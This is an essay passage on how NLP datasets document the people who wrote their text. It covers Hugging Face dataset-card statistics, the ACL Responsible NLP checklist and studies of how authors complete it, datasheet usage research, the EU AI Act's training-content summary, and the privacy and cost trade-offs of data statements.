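Most datasets shared online come with little of this information. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and data, and found that 71.5% had no dataset card, the site's standard form of documentation. Only 18% of the cards had content in the section on who produced the source data, and 12% described the annotators. If those rates hold for all the cards, about one dataset in 20 had a card with content in the source-data section.

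Popular datasets have much fuller dataset cards than unpopular ones. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 cards and found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or well-funded teams may produce both better datasets and better cards. A card can have content in every section without describing the people who wrote the text in the dataset.

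Documentation is better where researchers meet the people they record. *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024) reviewed 36 clinical speech datasets. Of these, 25 reported the speakers' ages and 23 their gender, but a third did not report the speakers' language. For dialect datasets, Zaghouani says that datasheets and data statements are used unevenly, and warns that a corpus without a record of its origins represents only the people who use a platform.

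### The conference checklist

Conferences can press researchers to report whose language their datasets contain. Authors who submit papers through ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main NLP conferences, must complete a checklist on responsible research. In item B5, they state whether they documented their data, including details such as domains, languages and demographic groups. Item D5 covers the demographics of annotators, and its guidance calls for a data statement that describes the writers and the population they are meant to represent.

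Authors can satisfy both items without describing any writers. B5 combines several kinds of information in one yes-or-no question, so a team that reports only "English tweets" could plausibly answer yes. D5 belongs to a section on annotators and human participants, which a team that only downloads posts may consider inapplicable. A justified "no" is not grounds for rejection, although editors reject papers that systematically omit justifications or references to the relevant sections.

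The organisers also decided to publish the completed checklists of accepted papers, beginning with a major conference in 2025 (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Jinnath and Zhao used these checklists in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) to examine 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They judged 44.9% of the justifications for answering no to be poor because they were empty or very brief. In 6% of checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answers to its sub-questions. These figures cover the whole checklist, so they show how carefully authors complete it, not how many describe the people who wrote the text in their datasets.

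Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for justifications. This would prevent blank justifications but not long, uninformative ones, and it could rule out adequate short ones such as "Twitter does not provide users' ages". Authors also have a reason to answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may simply have merited more yes answers, but authors who notice the pattern could still conclude that an honest no would hurt their chances of acceptance.

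In *ACL Ready*, Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024) observe that authors often complete the checklist at the last moment, and they offer a language-model tool to help. In a trial with 13 users, 92% found it useful and easy to use. Gebru and colleagues, and McMillan-Major and colleagues, oppose automating their own forms because writing the answers is meant to make builders think about their data. A tool can find details in a draft, but it can't supply those that nobody recorded, such as an unsaved search query.

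### Whether documentation changes what users do

There is little direct evidence on how people use dataset documentation. McMillan-Major and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karen Boyd, who asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while solving a problem with a deliberately troublesome dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

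The result suggests that datasheets help people notice problems. But the study was small and used a dataset with problems planted in it, and engineers who notice a problem may use the data anyway. A stronger study would give developers a choice of datasets, with and without statements, and test whether the models they build work better for the groups they are meant to serve.

### The EU's training-content summary

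The EU's AI Act requires a partial description of training data for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2, 2025, companies that put a new one on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content, using a European Commission template. Companies whose models were on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027.

The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Companies must describe the languages in the training data and can use a general field to describe regional or demographic characteristics. They do not have to count writers by age, gender or race. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A plain list of languages would not show when one has thousands of times as much text as another.

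For scraped data, large companies list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Since a few websites can supply most of a corpus, this list may cover most of the text, but small sites in minority languages could easily be missing from it. The list also works poorly for social media, because a single entry for Reddit would represent millions of writers.

The Swiss team behind Apertus, an open multilingual model released in September 2025, published a summary with it. A company that has published nothing for an older model is not yet breaking this rule, so a missing summary in late 2026 does not reliably show non-compliance unless one also knows when the model went on the market.

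### Costs, privacy and scale

Bender (2020), in *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*, calls data statements "one tool, not a panacea". They help a missing group only if somebody acts on them. Bender and Friedman illustrate this with an imaginary American hospital that builds software to spot disease outbreaks from tweets. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts the software and gets useless results, because one component was trained on edited American and British English and discards most local tweets as not English. A data statement for that component would have warned the Nigerian staff, but they would still have needed to replace it or have it retrained.

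Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a statement takes two to three hours if the builder already has the information. Collecting it can take far longer. They also imagined what might happen if conferences required detailed statements. In their scenario, fewer papers from under-represented regions appear because editors reject them over incomplete statements, and other researchers reuse old datasets instead of making new ones because they can copy the existing statements. That is a good argument for letting the checklist accept a justified "unknown".

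Privacy is a harder problem. If 12 people from one village contribute to a dialect corpus, and a table of age by gender shows only one man under 30, his neighbours may be able to identify him. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend describing the dataset as a whole and giving ranges for small groups. This protects people but makes it harder to check whether young men are adequately represented.

In 2020, Bender asked how anyone could safely use a model whose training data are too large to document thoroughly. Builders of a web corpus cannot interview its writers, but their software can record every source, filter and removal with little extra work. They can also have people read a random sample of pages. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the share of a common language to within about 3 percentage points, but it would probably miss a rare dialect. If one page in 6,000 contains AAE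 by a likely native speaker, as in the rough estimate for C4, a sample of that size has an 85% chance of containing none. Builders would need to search for such text and report how they searched.

The main reply to all these objections is that people cannot correct a dataset or test it fairly without knowing what is in it. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of voice datasets, similarly argues that developers can balance recordings only if they know how the speakers vary. This reply is strongest when a dataset's builders can ask people about themselves. If an entry lists the writers' race as unknown, developers cannot use it to weight the data or to test the model on different racial groups, though it does give them a reason not to assume that the model will work equally well for everyone.
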